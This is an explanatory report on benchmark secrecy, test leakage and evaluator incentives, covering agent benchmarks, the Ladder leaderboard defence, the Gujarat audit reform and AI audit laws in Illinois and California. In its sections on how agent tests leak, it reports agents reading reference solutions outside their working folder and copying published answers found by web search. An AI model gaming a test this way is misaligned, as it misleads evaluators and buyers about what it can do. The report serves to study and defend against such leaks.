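An agent can score much higher when answers are already public. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites results from CTFusion, a test that uses live hacking competitions. Agents solved 14.4% of a reused public set of challenges but 6.3% of the live ones. The live challenges may also have been harder, so leaked answers may not explain the whole difference. In another comparison, giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its submitted answers came from published solutions.

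### Why a secret draw can broaden training

Truong and colleagues designed their evaluation game to study narrow training. Each task f has a social importance μ(f), for example the share of real requests that are like it, and s(f) is the agent's score on it. The agent's value to society is:

value = Σ μ(f) × s(f)

The sum covers every task that matters, but the evaluator knows only some of these tasks. Before the developer builds an agent, the evaluator announces how it will choose tasks, which makes it the leader in a Stackelberg game.

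If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing by improving the agent on tasks outside it. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever the evaluator doesn't know every task, a published set can lead the developer to build an agent that isn't the best one for society. This is a worst-case result, and in practice an agent that learns to handle ordinary refunds may also get better at gift cards.

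A secret draw changes what the developer should do. Suppose a developer can build one of two refund agents, and gift cards make up 20% of real requests:

| | Ordinary refunds | Gift cards | All real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Generalist | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On a published test of ordinary refunds, the specialist scores 5 points higher than the generalist, so the developer builds the specialist. Suppose the evaluator instead keeps its tasks secret and draws some at random. If the developer believes that more than one task in eleven is about gift cards, it expects the generalist to score higher and builds the generalist. This is true even if the evaluator has no gift-card tasks, because the developer's choice depends only on its belief about the test.

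It follows that the result is only as good as the belief. Truong and colleagues prove this limit on the value society loses:

loss ≤ 4B × TV

B is the largest difference in score that two agents could have on a single task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the importance the developer assigns to each task and its true importance. The developer picks the agent that looks best under its beliefs, so society can lose from that choice only to the extent that those beliefs are wrong. If the developer thinks 5% of the tasks are about gift cards, TV is 0.15. The two agents differ by at most 50 points on either kind of request, so the limit is 30 points. The actual loss is 6 points, because the developer builds the specialist.

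### What each round reveals

A leaderboard that scored agents on one secret task would be very noisy. If the evaluator draws k tasks from a large pool, the variance of the score is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of an agent's success rates across tasks. A larger k reduces the noise, but it also reveals more tasks to developers if they see the k tasks after each round.

Truong and colleagues suppose that a developer starts with correct beliefs about importance and updates them as it sees tasks. With N possible tasks, and m revealed so far, its belief is a weighted average. The original belief has weight N/(m + N) and the mix of revealed tasks has weight m/(m + N). The belief can therefore have moved away from true importance by at most m/(m + N), which gives:

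loss ≤ 4B × m / (m + N)

With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 revealed each week, the limit is 0.08B after one week, 0.36B after five and 0.67B after ten. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the formula says nothing once m passes N/3, which happens in week 17. (A slightly tighter version of the proof halves the constant, and the formula then remains informative until week 50.)

The next table shows the trade-off for other numbers of tasks. It assumes success rates vary between tasks as much as they did for the first refund agent, and leaves out variation between trials.

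| Tasks drawn and revealed each week | Standard error of the score | Week in which the limit reaches B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.6 points | 67 |
| 20 | 6.3 points | 17 |
| 80 | 3.2 points | 5 |

Comparisons between agents are less noisy than these figures suggest if all the agents take the same tasks.

How quickly secrecy loses its effect depends heavily on how firmly the developer holds its first belief. The proof gives that belief the weight of N observations, but the theorem as stated gives it the weight of only one, which would make the limit useless from the first week. In the gift-card example, suppose the developer expects 20% of tasks to be about gift cards, then sees 20 tasks a week, none of which are. It switches to the specialist in week 61 if its first belief counts for as much as 1,000 observed tasks, and in week 7 if it counts for as much as 100. Evaluators can't observe how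 firm a developer's beliefs are, so they shouldn't rely on a bluff for long.

Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions. They used the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question depends on eight underlying skills. They then simulated a developer that must divide a fixed capacity among those skills. The pool contained 400 tasks, and the evaluator knew 90 of them, which covered only four skills.

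In a single round with the random draw, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible result. The published test limited it to the evaluator's four skills. Over 200 rounds of random draws, the loss grew, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks each round, but it stayed small. One graph shows losses below about 0.006 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, and another implies averages of about 0.04 in some of the worst settings, both far below the theoretical limit. The simulated developer behaves as the theory assumes, so the experiment can't show whether real developers respond to secrecy this way.

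### New kinds of task

Drawing new tasks from the same collection protects the answers, but developers can keep confirming which kinds of task the evaluator uses. Truong and colleagues therefore have the evaluator look for neglected kinds of task and replace a share ρ of its test with them each round. The difference between the test's mix of tasks and their true importance is then multiplied by about 1 − ρ each round, until it reaches a minimum that depends on how precisely the evaluator fills the gaps. If ρ is 10%, the difference halves in about seven rounds. In the simulation, the loss first rose and then fell when the evaluator replaced 10% or 20% of the test each round.

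An evaluator can find the gaps through complaints, incident reports and reviews of what the test covers. If customers complain that the refund agent mishandles gift cards, the evaluator writes gift-card tasks. In the model, worse failures prompt more complaints, so the evaluator tends to find the largest gaps first. Real evaluators may be much slower than the simulated one. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues.

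They also give a formula for the best number of tasks per round:

k* = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ)

With 1,000 possible tasks, ρ = 10% and σ = 0.28, the formula gives about three tasks a round. The score would then have a standard error of about 17 points, which is too large for ranking agents. The number of tasks is this low because the formula adds the variance to the theoretical upper limit on the loss, weighting the two equally, and the simulated losses were far below that limit. The formula is more useful for showing that an evaluator can safely reveal more of its test if it updates the test faster.

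### When private tasks widen the gap

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which secrecy sometimes makes scores less informative. The simulation has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, news media and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models play the developers, funders and regulator, and in others these actors follow fixed rules. Each run lasts 40 simulated months and ends with 13 benchmarks.

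The researchers measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that benchmark. When all the benchmarks went from public to private, the gap shrank on 10 of them and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs with language models.

The public version of the clinical reasoning test mainly rewards medical knowledge, while the private version gives more weight to general reasoning. The simulated developers are better at reasoning than at knowledge, so their scores rise on the private version, although the models are no more useful to doctors.

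This doesn't contradict the evaluation game, because "private" means something different in each:

| | Evaluation game | Ecosystem simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | A random draw from the evaluator's own tasks | Tasks that reward a different mix of skills from the public ones |
| What developers know about a public test | Exactly which tasks it contains | A rough estimate of the skills it rewards |
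| Main effect of secrecy | Developers train for more kinds of task | The same capabilities receive different scores |
| Outcome measured | Performance on everything that matters | Score minus customer satisfaction |

In the rule-based runs, the changed scoring accounted for 93–96% of the change in the gap, so training hardly mattered. When the private tasks rewarded the same skills as the public ones, no benchmark moved consistently in one direction. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about whether secrecy improves developers' incentives. A smaller gap also isn't necessarily an improvement, since scores can fall while customers get the same product.

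Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and they chose the skills, customer needs and scoring weights themselves. Which benchmarks widened depended on the other benchmarks in the set. They still give a useful practical warning that a secret test may not measure what it is publicly described as measuring, and that outsiders can't check whether it does.

### The Ladder

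Scores can leak information even if nobody sees the tasks. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with a simple attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. A participant submits many sets of random answers. Each set is about half right, but some score slightly better by luck. The participant keeps those sets and, for each question, submits their most common answer. This submission scores well above 50% on the leaderboard's questions but about 50% on any others.

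The Ladder limits what such a participant can learn:

1. The evaluator scores each submission on the secret tasks.
2. If the score beats the participant's previous best by more than a set margin, the evaluator reports the new score.
3. Otherwise, it reports the previous best again.

A participant therefore learns almost nothing from most submissions. With a margin of 2 points, the reported score can rise at most about 50 times, however many submissions the participant makes.

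With k submissions and n questions, the attack can make an ordinary leaderboard's error grow in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3). Raising the number of submissions from 100 to 400 doubles the first expression but increases the second by only 9%.

In a version of the Ladder that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 questions. This version showed only a small bias, while Kaggle's scoring method became badly misleading. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so this result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest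 contest, while the evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack.

For a refund leaderboard, the margin might be the 1.8 points calculated earlier for comparing two versions of an agent. But the theoretical guarantee is weak for small tests. With 120 requests, (1/n)^(1/3) alone is about 20 points. An identical agent can also clear the margin through a lucky set of trials, so the winner's curse remains.

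The Ladder also works less well when a participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder does nothing to prevent narrow training, because developers can tell which kinds of task to expect without seeing their scores.

### How agent tests leak

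The Kaggle attack assumes that participants can learn the answers only through their scores. Agent tests can leak in other ways, including through the companies that host the models. Each time the refund agent calls its model, it sends the customer's message and the results of its tool calls to the vendor's servers. Running 600 trials of up to ten turns can mean 6,000 calls. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with school exams, where candidates remember only part of what they saw. A vendor can log every word and might later train on it.

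A contract can forbid a vendor to keep the test data or train on it, but the evaluator can't easily check that the vendor complies. It is safer to assume that a vendor knows a task once its model has attempted it. Under that assumption, drawing k tasks in the trade-off described above reveals k tasks to each vendor, even if the evaluator never publishes anything.

Other leaks occur inside the environment. The refund tasks come from the retailer's mailbox, so if the agent can search old support tickets, it may find the original request and the staff's decision. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls this internal leakage. The retailer can prevent it by removing the original tickets from the agent's copy of the database.

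An audit for *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory in coding agents, found that agents could read files outside their working folder, including the reference solutions. The researchers moved the agents into containers and placed a decoy file outside to check that the agents couldn't reach it. The containers passed, but they still had network access, so the check doesn't cover leaks through the internet.

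Live websites are harder to control. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage through web search. The agent may find pages that only identify the benchmark, the source material for the question, or the question together with its answer, which the agent can copy instead of doing the research. Evaluators can't switch off browsing when it is part of the task, but they can write new tasks shortly before the test and record the date of each answer. The dates also help them notice when a website has changed and an answer is out of date.

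An evaluator can find leaks before the test counts by doing a trial run and searching everything the agent saw. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, requires an automatic search and a human reading before any scored run. The search produced 348 warnings across seven tasks, and the readers found no real leak among them. Many such warnings can be harmless because agents use phrases like "ground truth" for test cases they invented. The researchers deliberately made the search oversensitive, which is reasonable when a person can check the results.

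If an agent saw an answer, the evaluator still has to find out whether that affected the result. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) has a language model grade each case from 0 to 3, where 3 means that access to the answer led to a pass. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) instead runs an experiment that compares the effects of giving the agent a correct value and a matched incorrect one. In the refund test, the evaluator could plant an old ticket with the right decision in some trials and the wrong decision in others. If the agent's decisions change to match the ticket, it is copying instead of applying the policy.

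### Rules for a partly secret leaderboard

Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's tasks, answers and scoring thresholds private, but publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They model this on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Its administrators keep current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

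The AI leaderboard HELM publishes its prompts, outputs and scoring, which makes it easy to check but also easy to train for. SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboard, keeps its datasets secret and describes them only broadly, so outsiders have to trust the company.

A leaderboard for refund agents could divide its material like this:

| Material | Who can see it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, mix of requests, grading rules, run settings and 30 example tasks | Everyone | With each numbered version |
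| Scored tasks and answers | Named staff and outside reviewers | Retired after two quarters |
| Traces of scored trials | Named staff and outside reviewers | Published when the task retires |
| Scores and margins of uncertainty | Everyone | Every quarter |
| Record of who opened which task, and when | Outside reviewers | Updated automatically |

If the published mix of requests matches what shops really receive, the evaluator wants developers to train for it. But if the mix has gaps, developers may train too narrowly. The evaluator can therefore reserve 12 of the 120 tasks for kinds of request that fall within the published claim but aren't on the published list, and choose them from recent complaints. Developers then have a reason to prepare for more than the list, because the test really does include unlisted kinds of request.

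An evaluator could build each quarter's test from 90 new tasks and 30 from the quarter before. The shared tasks help link the two sets of scores. They can also reveal a leak, because an agent that has learned them should have a larger gap between its scores on the shared and new tasks than other agents do. With only 30 shared tasks, the evaluator would notice only a large advantage, of about 13 points or more. This scheme needs 360 new tasks a year, each with an answer key and a review, so a small evaluator might have to run fewer rounds.

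Access rules should make a leak traceable. If each outside task writer or reviewer receives a different subset of the tasks, the evaluator can narrow the source of a leak to a small group of people. It can keep a record of who has had access to each task, including every vendor whose model attempted it. Between official rounds, the evaluator can let developers test new versions on the public examples. If it also allows submissions against the secret tasks, it can use the Ladder.

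Secrecy also makes mistakes in the tasks harder to find. Outsiders could find the faults in SWE-bench because its tasks were public, but they couldn't do the same for a set that stays secret forever. Publishing retired tasks lets outsiders check them later, but by then the scores may have influenced purchases. Reviewers with no stake in any entrant should therefore check all 120 tasks before each round, which takes 20 hours at ten minutes a task. They should check the answers. Because of the problem in the ecosystem simulation, they should also check whether the secret tasks have the mix of requests that the evaluator has published. They can publish their findings without revealing any task.

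### NIST's sequestered testbed

In July 2026, NIST launched a programme called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to its road map (NIST, 2026), data providers contribute an original dataset that others can't access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests as a neutral third party. The data provider learns how leading models do on its own problem, and the model provider gets results that it can compare with its competitors'.

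The design is mostly public. NIST's *AITE Overview* links to a plan for each test and gives the test's metric and number of trials. The leaderboard is to name each model and report its scores with a measure of uncertainty. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified.

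So far AITE is small, and it doesn't test agents. It launched with results from a single model on three image-analysis tests:

| Test | Trials |
|---|---|
| Reading measurements used to tune quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices | 641 |
| Checking images of variants in the human genome | 10,000 |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 |

NIST plans to expand in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas. It also intends to make the existing tests harder as models improve, which would add new kinds of task as well as new examples. The road map sets no schedule for retiring data that models have already seen. NIST warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones.

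A version for agents would require NIST to host the order database, the simulated customer and the tools as well as a hidden dataset, and to run each agent for many steps. NIST would also have to decide who runs the model, because a vendor that ran its own model would see the tasks, while one that let NIST run it would have to hand over what may be its most valuable secret. NIST's AI evaluation centre began work on a related problem in March 2026. It is developing methods with OpenMined, a nonprofit, for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

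## How evaluators are paid, chosen and checked

Keeping tasks secret makes it harder for developers to practise on them, and for outsiders to notice when an evaluator is too lenient. Truong and colleagues assume a benevolent evaluator, but a real one also needs to pay its staff and keep its clients.

Suppose a testing firm runs the 600 refund trials for a developer, and the agent succeeds in 87% of them, short of the retailer's 90% threshold. Without inventing any results, the firm could reach the threshold by counting 18 doubtful trials as successes.

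### What an evaluator stands to gain

The most obvious temptation is repeat business. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators that depend on continuing demand from AI companies have a reason to produce favourable assessments. If those 18 trials bring the testing firm two more contracts, each with a profit of $100,000, leniency is worth $200,000 to the firm.

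Early access to models can be as valuable to evaluators as money. CAISI, NIST's AI evaluation centre, signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Edwards reports that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards. A public body doesn't need developers' fees but still depends on them for access to their models. A private evaluator that loses early access may be unable to publish results until after its rivals have.

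Reputation can encourage or discourage honest evaluation, depending on who hires the evaluator. A retailer choosing an evaluator wants one known for accuracy, while a developer that only needs a pass may prefer one known for leniency.

Funding and ideology can also push evaluators towards alarming results. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht observes that many prominent evaluators of dangerous capabilities share funders with organisations that lobby for mandatory evaluations. He also argues that startling findings attract more attention than careful estimates of how often a model misbehaves. Developers may welcome such findings too, because a dangerous model also sounds capable. Leicht describes these incentives but doesn't measure any bias. He proposes that governments or civil society hire for-profit evaluators with no policy mission. Who hires the evaluators matters more than what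 kind of organisation they are, since a for-profit evaluator hired by developers would still depend on them for repeat business.

### Influence over the design of a test

A developer can also try to influence what the evaluator measures. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this by letting a developer spend effort ℓ on changing the weight of each task j:

new weight(j) = old weight(j) + λ × ℓ × a(j)

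Here a(j) shows whether the task favours that developer, and λ measures how open the design is to influence. The developer must spend effort on influencing the design, but gains whatever the higher score brings. Influence is therefore more rewarding when the score has higher stakes and when λ is larger.

A developer may need little influence to change a ranking. In the earlier example of two refund agents, agent A led agent B by 84 to 83 when policy counted for 70% of the total. If B's developer persuades the evaluator to lower the weight of policy to 66%, B leads by 83.4 to 83.2. When first place is worth $10,000, the developer won't spend more than that on persuasion. When first place decides a $1 million contract, a seat on the evaluator's advisory board may be worth paying for. If the evaluator fixes the weights from customer data before anyone enters, λ is close to zero and lobbying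 achieves little.

Esposito and Zhang expect most influence to come through the choice of tasks: which capabilities the test includes, which failures it leaves out, and when the evaluator retires tasks that a developer finds inconvenient. Their result follows almost directly from their assumptions, and they don't estimate λ for any real test. Still, the result explains why a test that was good enough for research may need more protection once contracts or laws depend on it.

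They also argue that private evaluators spend too little on quality because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose an extra review of the refund tasks costs $30,000 and saves retailers $100,000 in bad purchases. If the evaluator can recover only a quarter of that saving through its fees, the review would bring in $25,000, less than it costs, so the evaluator skips it even though no one has bribed or pressured it.

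### When honesty pays

The capture model covers the developer's side and leaves out the evaluator's own profit. The simplest condition for an honest report is:

chance of a recheck × penalty > gain from a lenient report

If leniency is worth $200,000 to an evaluator and an independent body rechecks 10% of reports, the penalty must exceed $2 million to deter it. This assumes that a recheck always exposes leniency and that the evaluator cares only about its average profit. Many evaluators also care about doing honest work, so this threshold applies to those that don't.

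A small evaluator may be unable to pay a $2 million fine. If it has $500,000 and can close down when it is fined, a 10% chance of a recheck costs it at most $50,000 on average, which is less than the $200,000 it gains from leniency. Raising the fine wouldn't change this. To deter the evaluator, the recheck rate would have to exceed 40%, or the gain would have to fall below $50,000. If it had only $150,000, even the certainty of a recheck wouldn't deter it, assuming it kept the $200,000.

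The threat of losing future work can deter an evaluator that has little money to lose. Suppose an accredited evaluator has $500,000 and expects to earn $400,000 a year for five years. If its accreditor can bar it, the evaluator stands to lose $2.5 million instead of $500,000, which is enough to deter deliberate leniency. But if only three firms can test an agent's hacking skills, a regulator may hesitate to bar one of them. Liability insurance ensures that someone can pay, but it weakens the deterrent unless the insurer checks the evaluator's work or refuses to cover deliberate leniency.

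### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The rules already let the regulator decertify auditors for inaccurate reports and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, an audit often cost less than taking the required measurements, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking them.

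Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a reform on 473 plants over two years. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average.
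- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke. Repeat readings put the figure at 41%. Many false readings were just inside the limit, where they would attract little attention:

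| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants in the comparison, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The reform lowered that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the reform, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the reformed system.

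About six months after the last audits, emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at the others, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst violations.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues report some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also explain why each change might fail alone. Without rechecks, a plant could secretly pay the auditor on top of the flat fee. Even with rechecks, auditors known for leniency would still win business unless they were assigned at random. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. The higher fee probably didn't make honesty very profitable.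 The researchers estimate that taking the measurements added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the fee rose by 21,000.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

Central payment carries over most easily to agent evaluation, because it works with few evaluators and doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. Twenty retailers could each put $5,000 into a fund to pay for one $100,000 test of refund agents. The evaluator's fee would then not depend on pleasing a developer, and the retailers would share the cost of good testing, which benefits them all. The developer would still control access to its agent, so the retailers should agree to buy only from developers that submit to the test.

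Random assignment works less well in a small market. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. If only three firms can test a certain kind of agent, a developer with six products will be assigned each firm about twice, and the firms will know this. Suitable staff may also be scarce. Esposito and Zhang studied more than 1,000 professionals who do AI training and evaluation work through the hiring platform micro1. The pay premium over their main jobs was about 28 percentage points larger for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The figures come from a single company that supplies such workers, but they suggest that a second expert opinion would be expensive.

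If there are too few evaluators, a government can employ its own. Thurnherr and colleagues compare this with three other ways of developing tests: working with contractors, giving grants to outside groups, and leaving it to AI companies. A government institute is independent and can access classified information, but it is expensive. Contractors bring expertise but need coordination, while grants allow more experiments with less oversight. AI companies have the most expertise but also the clearest conflict of interest. The researchers favor a larger role for government when preventing a risk is very important and everyone else has competing incentives.

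Rechecks are the hardest part to copy. Two technicians can measure the same chimney, but two honest evaluators can get different scores for the same agent. A recheck will therefore miss some lenient reports and cast doubt on some honest ones, so the condition becomes:

chance of a recheck × (chance of catching leniency − chance of blaming an honest report) × penalty > gain

Suppose an evaluator adds 4 points to the refund agent's score. A second evaluator repeats the test, and the first pays the penalty if its score is higher by more than about two standard errors of the difference. An honest evaluator would then pay 2.5% of the time. With a 10% chance of a recheck and a gain of $200,000, the penalty depends on how the second evaluator works:

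| Recheck | Chance of catching the extra 4 points | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| New trials on the same 120 requests | 69% | About $3 million |
| Trials on 120 new requests | 17% | About $14 million |

Reusing the requests makes altered scores easier to catch, but it can't reveal whether the evaluator chose easy requests. New requests can, but only with a much larger sample. The best compromise is probably to rerun the same requests and have a second person check how the first evaluator chose them. Grading the saved traces again would take even less work and would reveal the 18 doubtful passes.

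Some conclusions can't be checked against a correct answer. Two experts may read the same traces and disagree about whether an agent's safeguards are adequate, as annotators in the international testing exercise disagreed about what counted as harm. In such cases, a second evaluator can check whether the first followed its published method, but not whether its judgement was right. Penalties should apply only to breaches of the method, or evaluators will learn to avoid unusual conclusions.

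Honest reports also have to affect someone's decision. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. Leicht complains that developers publish worrying results alongside new models with no visible effect on the release, and that this teaches everyone to ignore the next result. Retailers can give a test consequences by refusing to buy agents that fail it.

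### Other ways to keep evaluators honest

Several other devices could supplement or replace the parts of the Gujarat reform that don't carry over. Each depends on a different condition:

| Device | Works if | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Several evaluators | They work separately and publish every report | The developer shows only the most favourable report |
| Payment for accuracy | Later events show who was right | The answer comes late or never |
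| Peer prediction | Evaluators gather their own evidence | They agree on the same wrong answer |
| Bounties | Others can confirm a reported fault | Silence looks like safety |
| Insurance | Losses are measurable and the insurer can pay them | Very large losses exceed its funds |
| User reports | Users notice failures and have a reason to report them | Some kinds of failure never appear |

Using several evaluators helps only if the developer can't choose among their reports. If three honest evaluators each test the refund agent on their own 120 requests, the highest score will be about 2.4 points too high on average. If all three scores are public, the retailer can use the middle one, so one lenient evaluator can't move the result far. For example, if the scores are 80%, 80% and 90%, the retailer would use 80%.

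Accuracy pay can reward an evaluator for a forecast. Suppose the evaluator states a probability q that the agent will exceed the limit on wrong payouts within six months. The retailer then waits six months and deducts k × (q − result)² from the evaluator's fee, where the result is 1 if the agent exceeded the limit and 0 if it didn't. An evaluator that believes the probability is 30% loses least on average by reporting 30%. Reporting 10% instead raises its average deduction by only 0.04k, so k must exceed $5 million to outweigh a $200,000 gain from leniency. That brings back the problem of evaluators that can't pay. If central payment has already cut the gain to $2,000, k need only exceed $50,000. Accuracy pay therefore works better alongside central payment than in place of it. It also gives no information about agents the retailer rejects, because nobody sees how they would have performed.

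Peer prediction pays evaluators according to how their reports compare with one another, so the payer doesn't need to know the correct verdicts. Suppose two evaluators each judge an agent correctly 90% of the time and make their errors independently. If both report honestly, they agree on 82% of agents. If both pass every agent without testing it, they agree on 100%, so paying only for agreement would reward them for skipping the tests.

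A better rule takes how often two evaluators agree on the same agent and subtracts how often one's verdict on an agent matches the other's verdict on a different agent. Honest evaluators then score 82 − 62, or 20 points, and those that pass every agent score 100 − 100, or zero. But if both evaluators copy their verdicts from the same public benchmark, and it passes 74% of agents, they score 100 − 62, or 38 points. That is more than they would score by testing, even if the benchmark is wrong. In a market of a few firms that know one another and use the same software, agreement is weak evidence of honesty.

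Bounties pay outsiders to find faults that the evaluator missed. If a week of searching costs a researcher $4,000 and has a 5% chance of success, the bounty must exceed $80,000 to make the search worthwhile. A sponsor can lower that figure by providing a test environment and the saved traces. If nobody claims a low bounty, the sponsor learns very little about the agent, because researchers may not have searched.

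An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to want an accurate test. At the clothes shop, where 300 of every 1,000 requests don't qualify for a refund, a 2% rate of wrong payouts costs $540 and a 5% rate costs $1,350. If the insurer relied on a lenient report of 2% and charged $600, but the true rate was 5%, it would lose $750 on every 1,000 requests. It would learn of its mistake within weeks and could change evaluators. It has no such experience with rare disasters, and a loss in the billions could bankrupt it, so it has the least incentive to be careful about the largest risks.

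After release, users can report failures that the tests missed. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, an extended abstract on unfinished research, raises two problems: how to reward useful reports, and how to draw conclusions from people who chose to report. Suppose the refund agent makes 20 wrong refusals and 20 wrong payouts. If half of the wrongly refused customers complain and none of the overpaid ones do, the shop receives ten complaints, all about refusals. It might then make the agent more generous, even though half of the agent's errors were already too generous. Paying for each report would bring in more reports, but some would be invented. Reports are therefore good for finding new kinds of failure, but estimating how common a failure is requires a random sample.

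### Audit laws in Illinois and California

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first US state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the yearly audits begin in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Earlier laws in California and New York require developers only to describe how they use outside evaluators, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

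Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer has to keep it.

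The bill's audit provisions are closer to Gujarat's old system than to the reform. The ban on payment by result removes the crudest incentive, but an auditor can still hope to be rehired next year. The provisions don't require auditors to be assigned at random or a sample of audits to be rechecked, and a state official who sees only a redacted report would struggle to recheck one. The audit also covers whether the developer complied with the law, including the safety framework it wrote itself, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a developer ran every test it promised even if the tests were poor.

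California takes the opposite approach and regulates auditors without requiring audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits compliance with state AI law to be on a state register from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists the main independence rules. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audited matter at the client within the past 12 months. They must keep their records for ten years, and the state can remove them from the register for violations.

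SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must report their funding sources to the state each year. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI model, an audit under this law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Removal from the register is a useful penalty because it doesn't depend on how much money the auditor has. But it only hurts auditors if registration brings in work, and demand for voluntary audits may be small. The possible advantage in court could increase demand, though it gives companies a reason to want a favourable audit as well as an accurate one. The state can investigate alleged violations. Mondaq describes no routine rechecks, but the ten years of records would make them possible.

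The table compares these laws with Gujarat's two systems:

| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old | Plant | Plant | Plant and regulator |
| Gujarat, reform | Random draw | Central fund | Plant and regulator |
| Illinois | Developer | Developer | Public and state, with redactions |
| California | Company, from the state register | Company | Depends on the audit; verification organisations summarise their methods for the state |

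The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the California laws because national and international standards are still developing and separate state rules could fragment them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The alliance's objection is stronger against rules on audit methods than against rules on auditor independence, because an auditor with a stake in the result is a problem under any method.

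California's timetable is still changing. On 18 September, Newsom ordered the state to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. He also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on placing verification organisations inside AI companies. Mondaq gives two different deadlines for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

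Six leading developers also signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A company that hires a lenient auditor therefore risks its reputation but faces no legal penalty under the accord.

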